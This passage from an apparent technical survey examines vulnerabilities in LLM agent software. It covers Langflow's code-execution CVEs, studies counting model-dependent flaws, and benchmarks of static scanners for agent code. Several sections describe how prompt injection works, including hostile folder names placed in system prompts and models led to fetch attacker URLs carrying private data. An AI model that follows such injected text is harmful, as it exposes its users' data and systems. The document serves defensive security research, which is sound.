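This too is an ordinary software flaw, and an online game that saved its players' progress the same way would be just as vulnerable. But an agent gathers its state from more places. In the maintainers' demonstration, the stray half-character comes from a step in the agent's own work, as it might if the agent had fetched a damaged web page. Tests can easily miss the flaw because the dangerous format is used only when unexpected data makes the usual one fail. A fuzzer that generates malformed text would be more likely to trigger it than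 tests built from normal conversations.

Version 3.0.0 of the checkpoint package added an allowlist of types the loader may build and deprecated saving in JSON format. More fixes followed. In March, OSV's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026) reported that the msgpack format could also rebuild Python objects from a tampered checkpoint. According to TuxCare, a cache could fall back to pickle when msgpack failed in versions before 4.0.0. In July, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) announced that version 4.1.1 restricted the JSON loader further.

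An attacker can use these later flaws only after gaining write access to the application's checkpoint store or cache. The maintainers point out in the July advisory that this would already be a serious incident for most deployments, and they know of no real attack. The objection is fair, but write access to a database does not automatically give an attacker control of the server that reads it. Unsafe loading can give the attacker that control, and the server often holds keys that the database does not.

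### Langflow's code-validation endpoint, 2023 to 2025

Langflow users build an agent by joining boxes on a screen. Python code stands behind each box, and users can edit it. IBM now publishes the product's security bulletins. An endpoint is a web address where a server accepts requests from other programs, and several of Langflow's have led to `exec`. These are the main cases:

| CVE | Way in | Login needed | Fixed in |
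|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | Code-validation endpoint | No | 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Code sent to the public-flow endpoint | No | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-48519 | Code sent to the public-flow endpoint | No | 1.9.2 |
| CVE-2026-8481 | Code-validation endpoint | Yes | 1.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Automatic login, then the code-validation endpoint | No | 1.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-110186 | Code execution on the server | No | 1.13.0 |

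Langflow's code-validation endpoint checks the Python that a user has typed into a box. It received its first CVE number, CVE-2023-40977, in 2023. It was still open in early 2025, when Sunkavally, working for the security company Horizon3.ai, found it within minutes of starting to read the source code (*Unsafe at Any Speed*, 2025). Nearly every earlier version of Langflow appeared to be vulnerable.

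The endpoint ran only the import statements and function definitions in the code it received. Python does not run a function's body until something calls the function, but it evaluates any default values when it defines the function. In `def wait(seconds=2 * 60)`, for example, it computes 120 straight away, even if nothing ever calls `wait`. It also evaluates decorators, which are expressions that a programmer can attach above a definition, when it defines the function. An attacker could put code in either place, and the server would run that code while checking it.

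Horizon3.ai reported the flaw on 22 February 2025 and had to follow up through several channels before Langflow merged a fix on 5 March. Langflow released version 1.3.0 on 31 March. The CVE was published on 7 April and the first public exploit on 9 April, when more than 500 Langflow servers were visible on the internet. On 5 May the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2025-3248 to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use and set a 26 May deadline for action, according to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025).

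This attack does not involve a model. Text from a web request reaches `exec`, an ordinary flaw that any badly written web application might have. CodeQL's standard query for code injection looks for something close to this, although the analysis would have to follow the text through Langflow's parsing and compiling.

VulnCheck, the company that assigned the CVE number, classified the flaw as CWE-306, a missing login check on a critical function, but the US National Vulnerability Database classified it as CWE-94, code injection. The first classification implies that Langflow needed to require a login, and the second that it needed to stop executing code in order to check it. Version 1.3.0 added the login requirement but still executed the code.

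### The same endpoint again in 2026

In January 2026, two more records appeared for the endpoint. OSV's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026) traces the fault to the parameter that holds the code, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-0770* (2026) traces it to another parameter, `exec_globals`. Both say an attacker needs no login. SonicWall lists every version up to 1.7.3 as vulnerable to CVE-2026-0770, which is puzzling because the endpoint had required a login since 1.3.0.

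Langflow's default settings probably explain the contradiction. Langflow had an automatic login, on by default, for people who run it on their own computers and do not want to type a password. IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) describes how anyone who could reach the server over the network could request a token, a string that proves a user has logged in, and receive one with full administrator rights for 365 days. Other default settings could let a website steal a token through a visitor's browser.

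An attacker could therefore request a token and present it to the code-validation endpoint. IBM gave this combination its own number, CVE-2026-9198, and a severity score of 9.8 in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026). It affected every default installation of versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 that an attacker could reach. CISA has since added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, according to stack.watch (2026), a site that tracks published flaws.

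Researchers also reported that logged-in users could exploit the endpoint. IBM's *Code Injection Vulnerability in Code Validation Endpoint* (2026), dated 29 June, credits one researcher with CVE-2026-7873. Three days later, IBM's *Remote Code Execution via Code Validation Endpoint* (2026) credited another with CVE-2026-8481, for the same flaw. The official record of CVE-2026-8481 was published on 17 July, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026). By then the endpoint had at least seven CVE numbers.

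IBM scored CVE-2026-8481, which requires a login, at 9.9, slightly above the 9.8 it gave CVE-2026-9198, which requires none. The score is higher because IBM assumed that the damage from CVE-2026-8481 could spread beyond Langflow itself, but did not assume this for CVE-2026-9198, though the attacker runs code on the same server in both cases.

Version 1.10.1 finally stopped the endpoint from executing submitted code. The endpoint now only compiles the code, which means Python translates the text into its internal form and reports syntax errors without running it. The new check cannot find mistakes that appear only when a definition runs. That seems a minor drawback, since the user will discover them when running the agent.

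### When a login cannot be the repair

In Langflow, a flow is an agent that a user has built. Its owner can share it through the public-flow endpoint, which lets visitors use it without an account. Requiring a login on this endpoint would therefore defeat its purpose.

The visitor was supposed to run the owner's flow with the code the owner had saved. But the endpoint also accepted an optional parameter containing a complete flow, and if a visitor supplied one, Langflow built that flow instead, including any Python inside it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-379* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-33017, compares the flaw with CVE-2025-3248. Requiring a login had been enough to keep strangers from exploiting the earlier flaw, but here the right fix was to remove the parameter, which would limit a public flow to what its owner had saved without affecting its intended use.

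Langflow 1.9.0 addressed CVE-2026-33017, but Rapid7 records that until 1.9.2 visitors could still use the same endpoint to supply Python for the boxes of a public flow. In August, IBM disclosed a similar flaw, CVE-2026-19286, in an endpoint that lets agents call one another. Security NEXT's *「Langflow」に複数の深刻な脆弱性* (2026) says that the endpoint's controls against code execution were inadequate, and that an attacker needed no account if the server offered an agent publicly.

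### What a login leaves in place

A login protects a dangerous operation only if the parts of the program that issue, store and check logins are sound. Langflow has had flaws in most of those parts. Besides the automatic login, CVE-2025-34291 involved a failure to check which website a request came from. Langflow released a fix in December 2025, and CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) warned in May that attackers were using the flaw to run code without an account. A July bulletin from IBM (2026) lists hard-coded credentials, which are passwords or keys written into the program, with a severity score of 9.8.

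Another flaw, which looked much less serious, was in the endpoint that serves profile pictures. Before version 1.7.1, this endpoint could return any file that Langflow was able to read, including the one holding the key that signs its login tokens. An attacker who obtained the key could forge a login and reach every operation that only a login protected. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports attempts to exploit the flaw from 275 internet addresses between 19 and 31 August 2026.

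None of this would have helped an attacker run code through the validation endpoint once the endpoint stopped executing what it received. Removing an operation protects a server even when the login fails, but developers can remove only what the product doesn't need. Langflow has to run the Python its users write, so a stolen administrator token was dangerous with or without the validation endpoint.

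Sunkavally had doubted whether a code-execution flaw that requires a login should count as a flaw, because regular users could already run code on the server by design, with no sandbox. Sunkavally considered four Langflow CVEs from 2024 questionable on those grounds. The argument was strong in 2025 but has weakened since, because Langflow now lets administrators restrict custom code, and a user who gets around those restrictions gains something the owner did not mean to grant. IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in custom component validation* includes bypassing those restrictions among the harms. One of the August flaws, CVE-2026-19295, likewise let a logged-in user run operating-system commands on a server whose administrator had switched custom components off.

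As Sunkavally points out, every account on a server without those restrictions is still in effect an account on the machine. The remedy is applied outside Langflow, by isolating the machine and limiting what it can reach.

### Exploitation through the autumn of 2026

Attackers have repeatedly targeted Langflow. According to CrowdSec, CISA's list contained six Langflow vulnerabilities by late August, not counting the profile-picture flaw. On 1 September, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks through CVE-2026-0768, more than seven months after that flaw was published. In October the security company Rapid7 added six Langflow modules to Metasploit, a public toolkit that lets security testers and criminals run known attacks without writing their own. Five of the modules cover critical code-execution flaws, according to *Metasploit Ships Six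 Exploit Modules for Langflow* (Ferris, 2026).

*Langflow* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises four more vulnerabilities that IBM published on 28 October, affecting every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Two score 9.8 and require no account to exploit. CVE-2026-93680 lets an attacker bypass security checks through faulty authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 lets an attacker run arbitrary code on the server. Only version 1.13.0 fixes them, and IBM offers no workaround. Administrators who installed 1.10.1 in July to close the validation endpoint had therefore remained exposed.

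Attackers also still use old flaws. Posts that Intruder collected in November 2026 describe an attack on a decoy Langflow server through CVE-2025-3248, from an internet address that Microsoft had linked to a campaign run by AI agents. The patch was then 19 months old. The attacker was looking for keys for AI providers. Access to such credentials is one thing that agent software adds to an ordinary flaw, because a server that runs agents has to hold credentials for the models, databases and other services the agents use. Until version 1.11.0, Langflow also exposed some keys without any code execution, because the endpoint for reading a public flow returned the keys stored in that flow to anyone who requested it.

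### Where the model does write the code

Langflow also has flaws that depend on a model. Its Agentic Assistant writes the Python for a new box at a user's request. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33873* (2026) reports that Langflow validated this Python by running it and creating an object from the result. The validation endpoint had the same flaw, except that the user wrote the code there. An attacker needed access to the assistant and some influence over the model's output. In a related case from the October bulletin, CVE-2026-110193, a user with few privileges could get the assistant to generate and submit code containing operating-system commands.

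Langflow's component for asking questions about CSV files is closer to the data-frame agents of 2023. LangChain has since changed such agents so that developers must switch on a setting called `allow_dangerous_code` before the agent can use its code-running tool. An advisory in the OSV database shows that Langflow's component switched this setting on in its source code, so people who built flows with it never had to make that decision. Even a login that works perfectly offers little protection here, because the model reads the spreadsheet as well as the user's question, and someone else may have written the spreadsheet.

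## How much of the public record is specific to agents

The LoLLMs calculator, LangGrinch and Langflow's validation endpoint show how agent software can fail, but not how often each kind of failure occurs. Several research teams have read through hundreds of published flaws to find out. The share of flaws that depend on a language model ranges from 7% in one study to 37% in another. Much of that gap comes from differences in which software the researchers sampled and how they defined "depends on a model".

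### What each team counted

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) started from 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a site that pays people to find flaws in AI software. They merged the records for these components from three public databases, which left 2,888 distinct flaws, and inspected them by hand at about 100 a day. They kept a flaw if a language model was the attack's entry point, a step that carried the attack towards the vulnerable code, or the thing the attack harmed. Only 205 flaws, or 7%, qualified.

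Ma and colleagues' choice of components is a more likely explanation for the low figure than the widespread misclassification in vulnerability databases that they infer from it. Agents are one of eleven categories on Huntr's list, which also includes data-science libraries and web servers, and there is no particular reason to expect a flaw in a web server to involve a language model.

In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues studied only agent software, choosing the 50 projects with the most stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub. They collected 221 flaws in these projects from the CVE database, the projects' own advisories and public bug reports. The bug reports matter because developers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory. For each flaw, the team recorded where in the agent it arose and why.

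Shen and colleagues call 82 of the 221 flaws (37%) agent-specific, because an attack on them has to go through the prompts, the model or the retrieval component, which finds documents to add to a prompt. The user interface accounted for 95 of the flaws, which were much like those in any other web application. The most common cause, with 52 flaws, was passing the model's output to a tool without proper filtering.

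Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub's advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for words such as "llm" and "langchain". They found 295 advisories covering 133 packages, of which 33 turned out to have little to do with language models. From the 260 advisories for the other packages they drew 100 at random. Two people then labelled each one using a list of ten risks to language-model applications from OWASP, a foundation for software security. The most frequent labels were these:

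- Supply Chain, for risks from compromised models, data, tools or dependencies (44 advisories)
- Excessive Agency, for models with too much autonomy or permission (20)
- Prompt Injection (18)
- Sensitive Information Disclosure and Unbounded Consumption (17 each)
- Improper Output Handling, for using a model's output without checking it (12)

An advisory could carry several labels, and 37 did.

Shifat and colleagues also counted the CWE types in all 295 advisories. Code injection was the most common with 24, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization with 22 each. They conclude that language-model software has produced no new kind of coding weakness, which agrees with the cases in earlier sections. But counting CWE types is a poor way to find a new kind of weakness, because whoever files an advisory tends to pick the closest existing type.

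In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu (2025) studied 50 GitHub advisories, 21 for applications built around a model and 29 for inference frameworks, the software that runs a model on a user's own hardware. Fifteen of the 29 inference-framework advisories had no CWE type. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues argue that the CWE catalogue fits poorly with features such as prompt caching, though they accept that some of the fifteen were memory errors that someone could have classified.

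A flaw in an application counted as specific to language models if the harm fell on the model or its data. Three of the 21 application flaws met that test. One leaked the access token for a locally run model, one exposed users' chats and one leaked an API key. All three came from missing access checks, a mistake that could also occur in an online shop.

The team also summarises a survey of 75 projects in the language-model supply chain. The survey sorted risks by 13 stages in a model's life and highlighted insecure model downloads, unsafe deserialization and dependencies. A flaw's stage does not indicate whether the model's output played any part in the attack.

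*A Characterization Study of Bugs in LLM Agent Workflow Orchestration Frameworks*, by Xue, Zhao and colleagues, classifies 1,026 fixed bugs of every sort, not just security flaws, from LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack. Mistakes in program logic caused 38% of them, and incorrect use of programming interfaces caused about a quarter. None of the nine causes is a security category, and a missing security check could easily be filed under logic. The symptoms are slightly more informative about security, because almost a third of the bugs crashed the program, and a crash that any visitor can trigger on a shared server is a denial of service. Xue and colleagues did not record who could trigger each crash, so their figures cannot give a share of security flaws.

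### Sorting the records into the three kinds

The study by Shen and colleagues is the easiest to convert, because its root causes describe the path the data took. Of the 82 agent-specific flaws, 52 arose when the software passed model output to a tool, seven arose when it parsed the model's reply, and three let a script written by the model run in a user's browser. These 62 model-output flaws make up 28% of the sample.

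The other 20 involve prompt files, documents, retrieval or model settings, and at least some are ordinary. For example, in CVE-2024-11958, LlamaIndex's retriever for the DuckDB database pasted the search text directly into a database command. This is standard SQL injection, which could also occur in a library catalogue's search box, even though retrieval may be an agent feature. Counting most of the 20 as ordinary puts the ordinary share at roughly 70%.

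The OWASP labels fit less well. Improper Output Handling, the closest match to a model-output flaw, applies to 12 advisories in 100. Adding Prompt Injection and Excessive Agency raises the total to about 29, after allowing for overlap. Supply Chain, the largest category, can't be assigned to any of the three kinds. Nine of its advisories involve operating-system commands and six a missing login check, but the label alone isn't enough to tell whether a model's reply supplied the command.

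At most 7% of Ma and colleagues' records are model-output flaws. Their criteria set only an upper limit because a flaw can harm a model without the model's output reaching a dangerous operation, and they found that the model was most often the target of the attack.

| Study | Sample | Test for model involvement | Share that met it | Nearest count of model-output flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 2,888 flaws in 230 AI components | Model is entry point, carrier or target | 7% | At most 7% |
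| Shen and colleagues | 221 flaws in 50 agent projects | Attack needs prompts, model or retrieval | 37% | 28% |
| Shifat and colleagues | 100 GitHub advisories | Any of three OWASP labels | About 29% | 12% |
| Gomez-Rangel and colleagues | 21 application advisories | Harm falls on the model or its data | 14% | None of the three flaws that met the test |

None of the studies measures policy flaws. The category whose name comes closest is Excessive Agency, and the weaknesses most often recorded with it are command injection and operating-system command injection, which suggest a missing guard in the code rather than a policy flaw.

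The distinction matters for repairing the code. Ma and colleagues built working demonstrations of 101 of the flaws they studied and asked five AI coding agents, each with two models, to fix them. The best combination, OpenHands with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, correctly repaired 54. It fixed 8 of the 28 flaws that involved prompt injection (29%) and 46 of the other 73 (63%). Ma and colleagues also compare the overall result with the agent's 72% on SWE-bench Verified, but that benchmark tests general software repair, so the difference within their own sample is better evidence that the distinction matters.

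Two of the failed patches resemble mistakes that human maintainers have made. A LlamaIndex component ran SQL written by the model, and the patch wrapped the query in a library function but still let it run any SQL the model wrote. In Vanna, which runs model-written Python to draw charts, the patch restricted the code so tightly that ordinary charts stopped working.

### Flaws that are hard to place

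Server-side request forgery (SSRF) can occur when a tool downloads a page from whatever web address it receives. A server can often reach machines inside its owner's network that outsiders cannot, so an attacker who controls the address may be able to read internal pages. Shen and colleagues recorded 20 cases of SSRF, and it was the most common type of vulnerability in the application advisories that Gomez-Rangel and colleagues read.

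A short function that fetches a web address can have three kinds of flaw, and the label "SSRF" (server-side request forgery) does not distinguish them. If the function fetches an internal address that a visitor typed into a form, the flaw is ordinary. If the model supplies the address and the function never checks whether it is internal, the flaw is a model-output flaw. Even if the developer blocks internal addresses, an attacker could still lead the model to request a page on the attacker's own public website, with private data from the conversation written into the address. This is a policy flaw, because the function works as designed but nobody decided which outside sites the agent may contact.

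The studies' categories can differ from the ones here, as they do for a flaw in LangChain's SitemapLoader. The loader reads a website's sitemap, a file that lists the site's pages, and downloads every address in it for an agent to search later. Whoever writes the sitemap can include an internal address. Shen and colleagues count this flaw as agent-specific because it occurs in the retrieval component. But it is ordinary by the definition used here, because no model chooses the address and a search engine's crawler could have the same flaw.

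Unsafe deserialization flaws are hard to classify because a conventional flaw can be reached through a model. LangGrinch is a conventional flaw of this type, although the usual way to reach it was through a model's reply. Ma and colleagues count any flaw in which the model carries the attack. Unsafe deserialization is the second most common type among their 205 flaws, with 19 cases, so some of the flaws they attribute to the model may be conventional ones that an attacker can also reach without it.

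A folder name that ends up in a system prompt is even harder to classify. Suppose a coding agent writes the name of the current folder into its system prompt so that the model knows where it is working. Someone shares a project with instructions in a folder's name, and the model follows them as if the developer had written them. This is not an ordinary flaw, because the name would be harmless text without a model, but the model's output has not reached anything dangerous yet either.

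If the agent runs commands from the model's reply without an adequate guard, it has a model-output flaw, which an attacker could exploit through a web page just as well as through a folder name. If all the guards work and the agent misuses only powers that its owner gave it, the result is a policy failure. In both cases the developer also made a separate mistake by placing a stranger's text among trusted instructions. The three kinds describe what happens after the model replies, so a mistake in building the prompt fits none of them well.

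Such mistakes seem to be a small part of the record. Shen and colleagues attribute three of the 221 flaws they studied to unsafe user input in prompt templates. In Shifat and colleagues' labelled sample, only about five of the 18 Prompt Injection advisories were not also labelled as mishandled output or excessive agency.

### Which flaws never reach the record

Published records probably understate the shares of model-output and policy flaws in the software people use, because most of the known gaps in those records involve these two kinds of flaw.

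Some flaws are missing from the public record because maintainers regard them as features. In a discussion quoted by Shen and colleagues, a LlamaIndex developer pointed to the project's security policy, under which SQL vulnerabilities are "generally not eligible for bounty or CVE". In ten cases, developers accepted that a flaw posed some risk but did not act, and most of these involved model output passed to a tool. Few maintainers would call a missing login check a feature, so this bias lowers the model-output and policy shares and raises the ordinary share. Some disputed flaws are still recorded, including the LlamaIndex feature under discussion (CVE-2024-23751) and a flaw in the inference framework vLLM that its maintainer declined to patch.

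The format of advisories also tends to hide flaws specific to agents. Shifat and colleagues point out that GitHub's advisories have fields for the affected package, its versions, the severity and the CWE type, but none for the model's part in an attack. When a model makes a bad choice with a tool that works correctly, there may be no faulty line to describe and no corrected version to recommend, so policy flaws tend to go unreported. Model-output flaws do get advisories, but often under labels such as command injection, so anyone who counts only the labels will mistake them for ordinary flaws. The labels can also be wrong. Shen and colleagues found a code-injection flaw, CVE-2024-23752, filed as a missing authorization check. Reading every record, as Ma and colleagues did, reduces these errors, but only if the description or the patch shows how the model was involved.

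Popularity has a less predictable effect. Shen and colleagues chose projects by their stars, Gomez-Rangel and colleagues required more than 1,000 stars for applications, and Huntr pays people to search the components that Ma and colleagues studied. Heavily searched projects have more published flaws, but the mix depends on what the searchers know how to find. Web-security specialists and their existing tools mostly find ordinary flaws, while a team that builds a tool for one kind of model-output flaw can raise the share of those flaws. Liu and colleagues searched for ways to run code through a model, which led to 13 CVEs. That is a large number compared with the 52 tool flaws in the sample of Shen and colleagues, even if only some of the 13 fall within it.

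Repeated reports also distort the shares, because a study may count each CVE number as a separate flaw. If a study does not merge them, the seven or more CVE numbers for Langflow's validation endpoint inflate the share of ordinary flaws, and the several for PALChain inflate the share of model-output flaws.

All of these studies draw on open-source software. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues also searched the US National Vulnerability Database but excluded its results, partly because some concerned closed commercial products. A company that hosts an agent on its own servers can fix a flaw without asking customers to install anything, so it has less reason to publish an advisory. The public record therefore misses flaws of every kind. Although no public count exists to test this, the gap is probably largest for policy flaws, because many commercial assistants can already read their users' email and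 documents, and an attacker may need only to misdirect that access.

Programs that developers build on top of a framework are also thinly covered. A company that writes an agent for its own staff has no outside users to warn, so a flaw in that agent would seldom get a CVE number. The advisories mostly describe shared components, but many of the decisions about which tools a model may use, and with what checks, are in code that nobody else installs. In *AGENTFLOW*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a static analyser over 5,399 programs built on frameworks and reported 238 cases in which untrusted input could travel through a prompt to a powerful tool, more than the 205 model-related flaws that Ma and colleagues found in three public databases. The comparison is loose, because the analyser reports every path that a program's structure permits, including some that a model might never take.

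## What general-purpose scanners find in agent code

Two teams have tested general-purpose scanners on agent code, one on JavaScript and TypeScript and the other mainly on Python. In both tests, each standard scanner missed about three quarters of the flaws or more. These results are surprisingly poor, because most published flaws in agent software are ordinary ones that such scanners ought to handle well. However, both teams were promoting their own tools, and the details of each test affect how much weight the scores deserve.

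### OpenClaw's advisories as a test

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a set of scanning rules called ClawAudit and tested it on OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. They started with the 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. For each one, they looked up the code change that fixed the flaw and downloaded the changed files from just before the fix. They dropped 130 advisories whose fix they could not recover and another 26 whose fix changed no JavaScript or TypeScript code. The remaining 446 make up a benchmark called OpenClawBench.

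The most common type, with 77 advisories, is authorization bypass (CWE-863), in which someone gets around a check on what they are allowed to do. Path traversal, in which a file path leads outside the folder a program should stay in, is next with 31, followed by command injection (30), server-side request forgery (20) and missing authorization (18). Zhang, Li and colleagues call such flaws "ordinary software faults", made more dangerous by the agent's access to the user's files, passwords and command line.

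The team split the advisories by date. It used the 229 published before 1 April to write 47 rules for Semgrep and 30 queries for CodeQL. It collected the other 217 only after finishing the rules, and ran the test on them once. For comparison, it also ran both scanners without the new rules, using about 2,815 standard rules in Semgrep Pro, the paid edition, and the extended set of 104 JavaScript security queries in CodeQL.

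| Scanner | Recall on the 229 advisories used to write rules | Recall on the 217 held-out advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep Pro | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| CodeQL | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| Semgrep Pro and CodeQL together | 32.3% | 31.3% |
| Semgrep Pro with ClawAudit's rules | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit's queries | 79.0% | 75.1% |

The improvement was similar for minor and critical flaws. Even the custom rules did poorly on a few types, such as incomplete lists of blocked items, where the vulnerable code looks the same as correct code.

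### What an agent-specific rule looks for

The clearest improvement involved symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file or folder somewhere else. Suppose an agent may read only the files in a project folder, and the project contains a link to the user's saved passwords. The path passes a check of its text because the link is inside the folder, but the operating system then follows the link and opens the file outside. An adequate guard finds where the path leads and checks that location.

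Many of ClawAudit's rules flag functions that perform a risky operation without calling the matching guard. For links, the operation is resolving or opening a path, and the guard is a check for links. Semgrep Pro's standard rules detected none of the 15 link advisories, and CodeQL's detected three. With ClawAudit's rules, each scanner detected 13. These counts cover the whole benchmark, including advisories the team studied while writing the rules, so they are weaker evidence than the held-out totals.

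A related query, which the team prints in full, looks for path traversal. It would flag the second line of this function:

```js
function readNote(filename) {
  const fullPath = path.join(projectFolder, filename);
  return fs.readFileSync(fullPath);
}
```

The query reports a finding when the name of any value passed to `path.join` contains a suspicious word, such as "filename", "user", "input" or "req", unless the surrounding function calls any of eight likely guards, including `startsWith` and `realpath`.

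This query runs on CodeQL but does not trace data. If a developer renamed `filename` to `name`, the query would no longer report the flaw. A harmless variable called `frequency` would count as suspicious because it contains "req". Any call to `startsWith` in the function would count as a guard, even if it checked unrelated text.

Only three of the 47 Semgrep rules and four of the 30 CodeQL queries concern prompts. One of these Semgrep rules flags code that inserts a variable with a name like `workspaceDir` into a text template without first passing it through a cleaning function, which catches hostile folder names that end up in the system prompt. Most of the other rules and queries look for flaws in file access, network requests and permissions, so the recall figures mainly measure how well the scanners find ordinary flaws in an agent's code.

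CodeQL gained more from the new rules than Semgrep did, especially on authorization. Across the whole benchmark, it found 81% of the authorization bypasses, against 58% for Semgrep. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how much code each tool checks. A CodeQL query can recognise a guard anywhere in the function, while a Semgrep rule checks only the code immediately around the risky operation. That explanation is incomplete, because recognising more guards should lead a rule to report fewer findings, and a scanner can score on this benchmark only by reporting something. The CodeQL queries may simply have been broader.

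### Why the standard rules missed so much

The team gives three reasons why the standard rules scored low. First, the rules were designed for conventional websites. They are good at finding problems such as weak random numbers and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another visitor's browser. Agents spend more of their time opening command shells, loading add-ons and fetching addresses that a model supplies.

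Second, guard functions have different names in each project. OpenClaw-style code might call `isPrivateIp` before fetching an address, or `redactUrl` before writing one to a log. A general rule is written without knowledge of these functions or of which operations ought to call them.

The third reason is speed. When the team scanned the whole OpenClaw repository, which had 16,433 JavaScript and TypeScript files, 21 of CodeQL's 104 standard queries did not finish within four hours each, including the main queries for command injection and server-side request forgery. The team does not claim that the same queries would be this slow on other projects.

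CodeQL's 13.8% score comes from scans of the benchmark's small sets of files, which all finished within the one-hour limit, so slow queries cannot explain it. A more likely cause is how the team built the benchmark. Each snapshot contains only the files that the fix changed, averaging less than 30 kilobytes. If the code that receives a web request is in a file the fix didn't change, the snapshot omits it, and a standard taint query has no source to trace from.

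ClawAudit's path query, like any rule that examines one function at a time, loses nothing when the rest of the program is missing. The comparison therefore favours the custom rules. CodeQL's standard queries might have found more flaws if they had finished running on the whole program.

### What counted as a hit

The benchmark counts an advisory as detected if the scanner reports anything in a file that the fix changed, even if the finding is on the wrong line or describes the wrong type of flaw. The snapshots contain only those files, so "recall" here means the share of snapshots in which the scanner reported something outside the test code. The team chose this loose standard because fixes often move or restructure code, making it hard to match findings to lines. They acknowledge that it may count some findings unrelated to the flaw.

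Under this standard, a rule that fires often gets credit for finding flaws whether or not it recognises them. Estimating how many matches are due to chance would require a baseline, the share of similar files without a known flaw in which the same rules also report something. The team does not report that figure.

A scan of the whole repository using CodeQL with ClawAudit's queries produced 3,756 findings outside test files, or about 0.23 per file. If these were scattered at random, the changed file in a one-file fix would contain a finding roughly 20% of the time, and at least one of the files in a five-file fix would contain one about two thirds of the time. Real findings cluster in certain files, which lowers these odds. But security fixes often change the files that handle paths, permissions and network requests, where the rules probably fire most, and this would raise the odds.

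The estimate is too crude to subtract from the 75.1%, but it shows that luck could account for a substantial part of that figure. Scanning the repaired versions of the same files would be a better test, because a rule that had detected the actual flaw should stop reporting it after the fix.

The similar scores on older and newer advisories could mean that the rules capture recurring mistakes and don't just fit the examples, as the team argues, but rules that fire on a large share of all files would also score about the same on both sets. Scores did fall where the CodeQL queries were narrow. With the new queries, CodeQL's recall for command injection dropped from 90% of 20 older advisories to 60% of 10 newer ones. The team attributes the drop to two queries that matched a narrower form of the mistake than the newer advisories contained.

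The standard scanners benefited from the same generous scoring, so some of their hits may be accidental too. Semgrep Pro detected 47 of the held-out advisories and CodeQL detected 30, but they had only nine in common. If they had flagged snapshots independently, the expected overlap would have been six or seven. The small overlap could mean that the scanners detect different kinds of flaws, which would be a good reason to run both, but it could also mean that many of the hits were luck.

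Recall can be misleading without a baseline, as research on a different kind of code shows. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested scanners on applications that AI models had written. Among the working applications from one DeepSeek model, Semgrep flagged 32.4% of those that the researchers could exploit. However, only 38.6% of the flagged applications were exploitable, compared with 41.0% of all the working ones, so picking applications at random would have been a slightly better way to find exploitable ones. The flags were a little more useful for a larger Qwen model, with 68.0% of flagged applications exploitable against 61.2% overall.

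### How many findings on live code were real

The team also estimated precision by running both scanners, with ClawAudit's rules added, on OpenClaw's code as of 5 June 2026. Semgrep produced 3,473 findings outside test files, and CodeQL produced 3,756. At five minutes per finding, one person would need about seven weeks to check Semgrep's list.

A reviewer checked 25 findings from each scanner and found that only three from each (12%) were real. With so few findings, the 95% confidence interval for each scanner runs from about 2.5% to 31%. A finding counted as real if the code matched the pattern that the rule describes, whether or not an attacker could exploit it.

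Multiplying 12% by the totals, which gives about 420 and 450, is not a valid way to estimate the number of real flaws in the lists, because the team stratified its sample by rule. It spread the 25 findings across the rules that had fired, so a rule with a handful of findings could count for as much as a rule with hundreds.

Suppose one rule produces 900 findings, all false, and another produces 100, all real. A sample of ten from each would be 50% real, although only 10% of all the findings are. Correcting for this requires the number of findings for each rule and a reliable estimate of each rule's precision. A sample of 25 spread over many rules is too small to provide those estimates. The confidence interval has the same limitation, because it describes a sample balanced across rules and not the full list a developer would receive.

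The true share is probably below 12%. Each of the six real findings came from a different, narrow rule, such as one for permission checks that allow access by default and another for servers that send internal error details to users. The rules that fired most often, including a path rule like the one above, produced no real findings in the sample.

Zhang, Li and colleagues sensibly conclude that developers should use the narrow rules first and combine the broad ones with data tracing or some other filter. They present the full set of rules as an aid for auditors, who have time to check many false alarms.

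### Agent Audit and its benchmark

Agent Audit, which Zhang, Nian and Zhao described in March 2026, is a separate scanner built for agent software, whereas ClawAudit adds rules to existing scanners. Agent Audit examines Python code, stored passwords and keys, system privileges, and configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to outside programs, called MCP servers, that provide tools. The configuration file lists the servers an agent uses and may set what they can access, such as particular folders.

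In Python code, Agent Audit recognises 12 ways of declaring a tool, including the `@tool` line in the calculator example. It then traces data from the function's parameters to dangerous operations and gives each finding a confidence score between 0 and 1. Findings inside a tool start at 0.90 and those in ordinary functions at 0.55. If the scanner recognises a guard, it multiplies the score by 0.20. It marks findings that score 0.92 or more as needing immediate action, shows those from 0.60 as warnings and those from 0.30 as information, and hides the rest.

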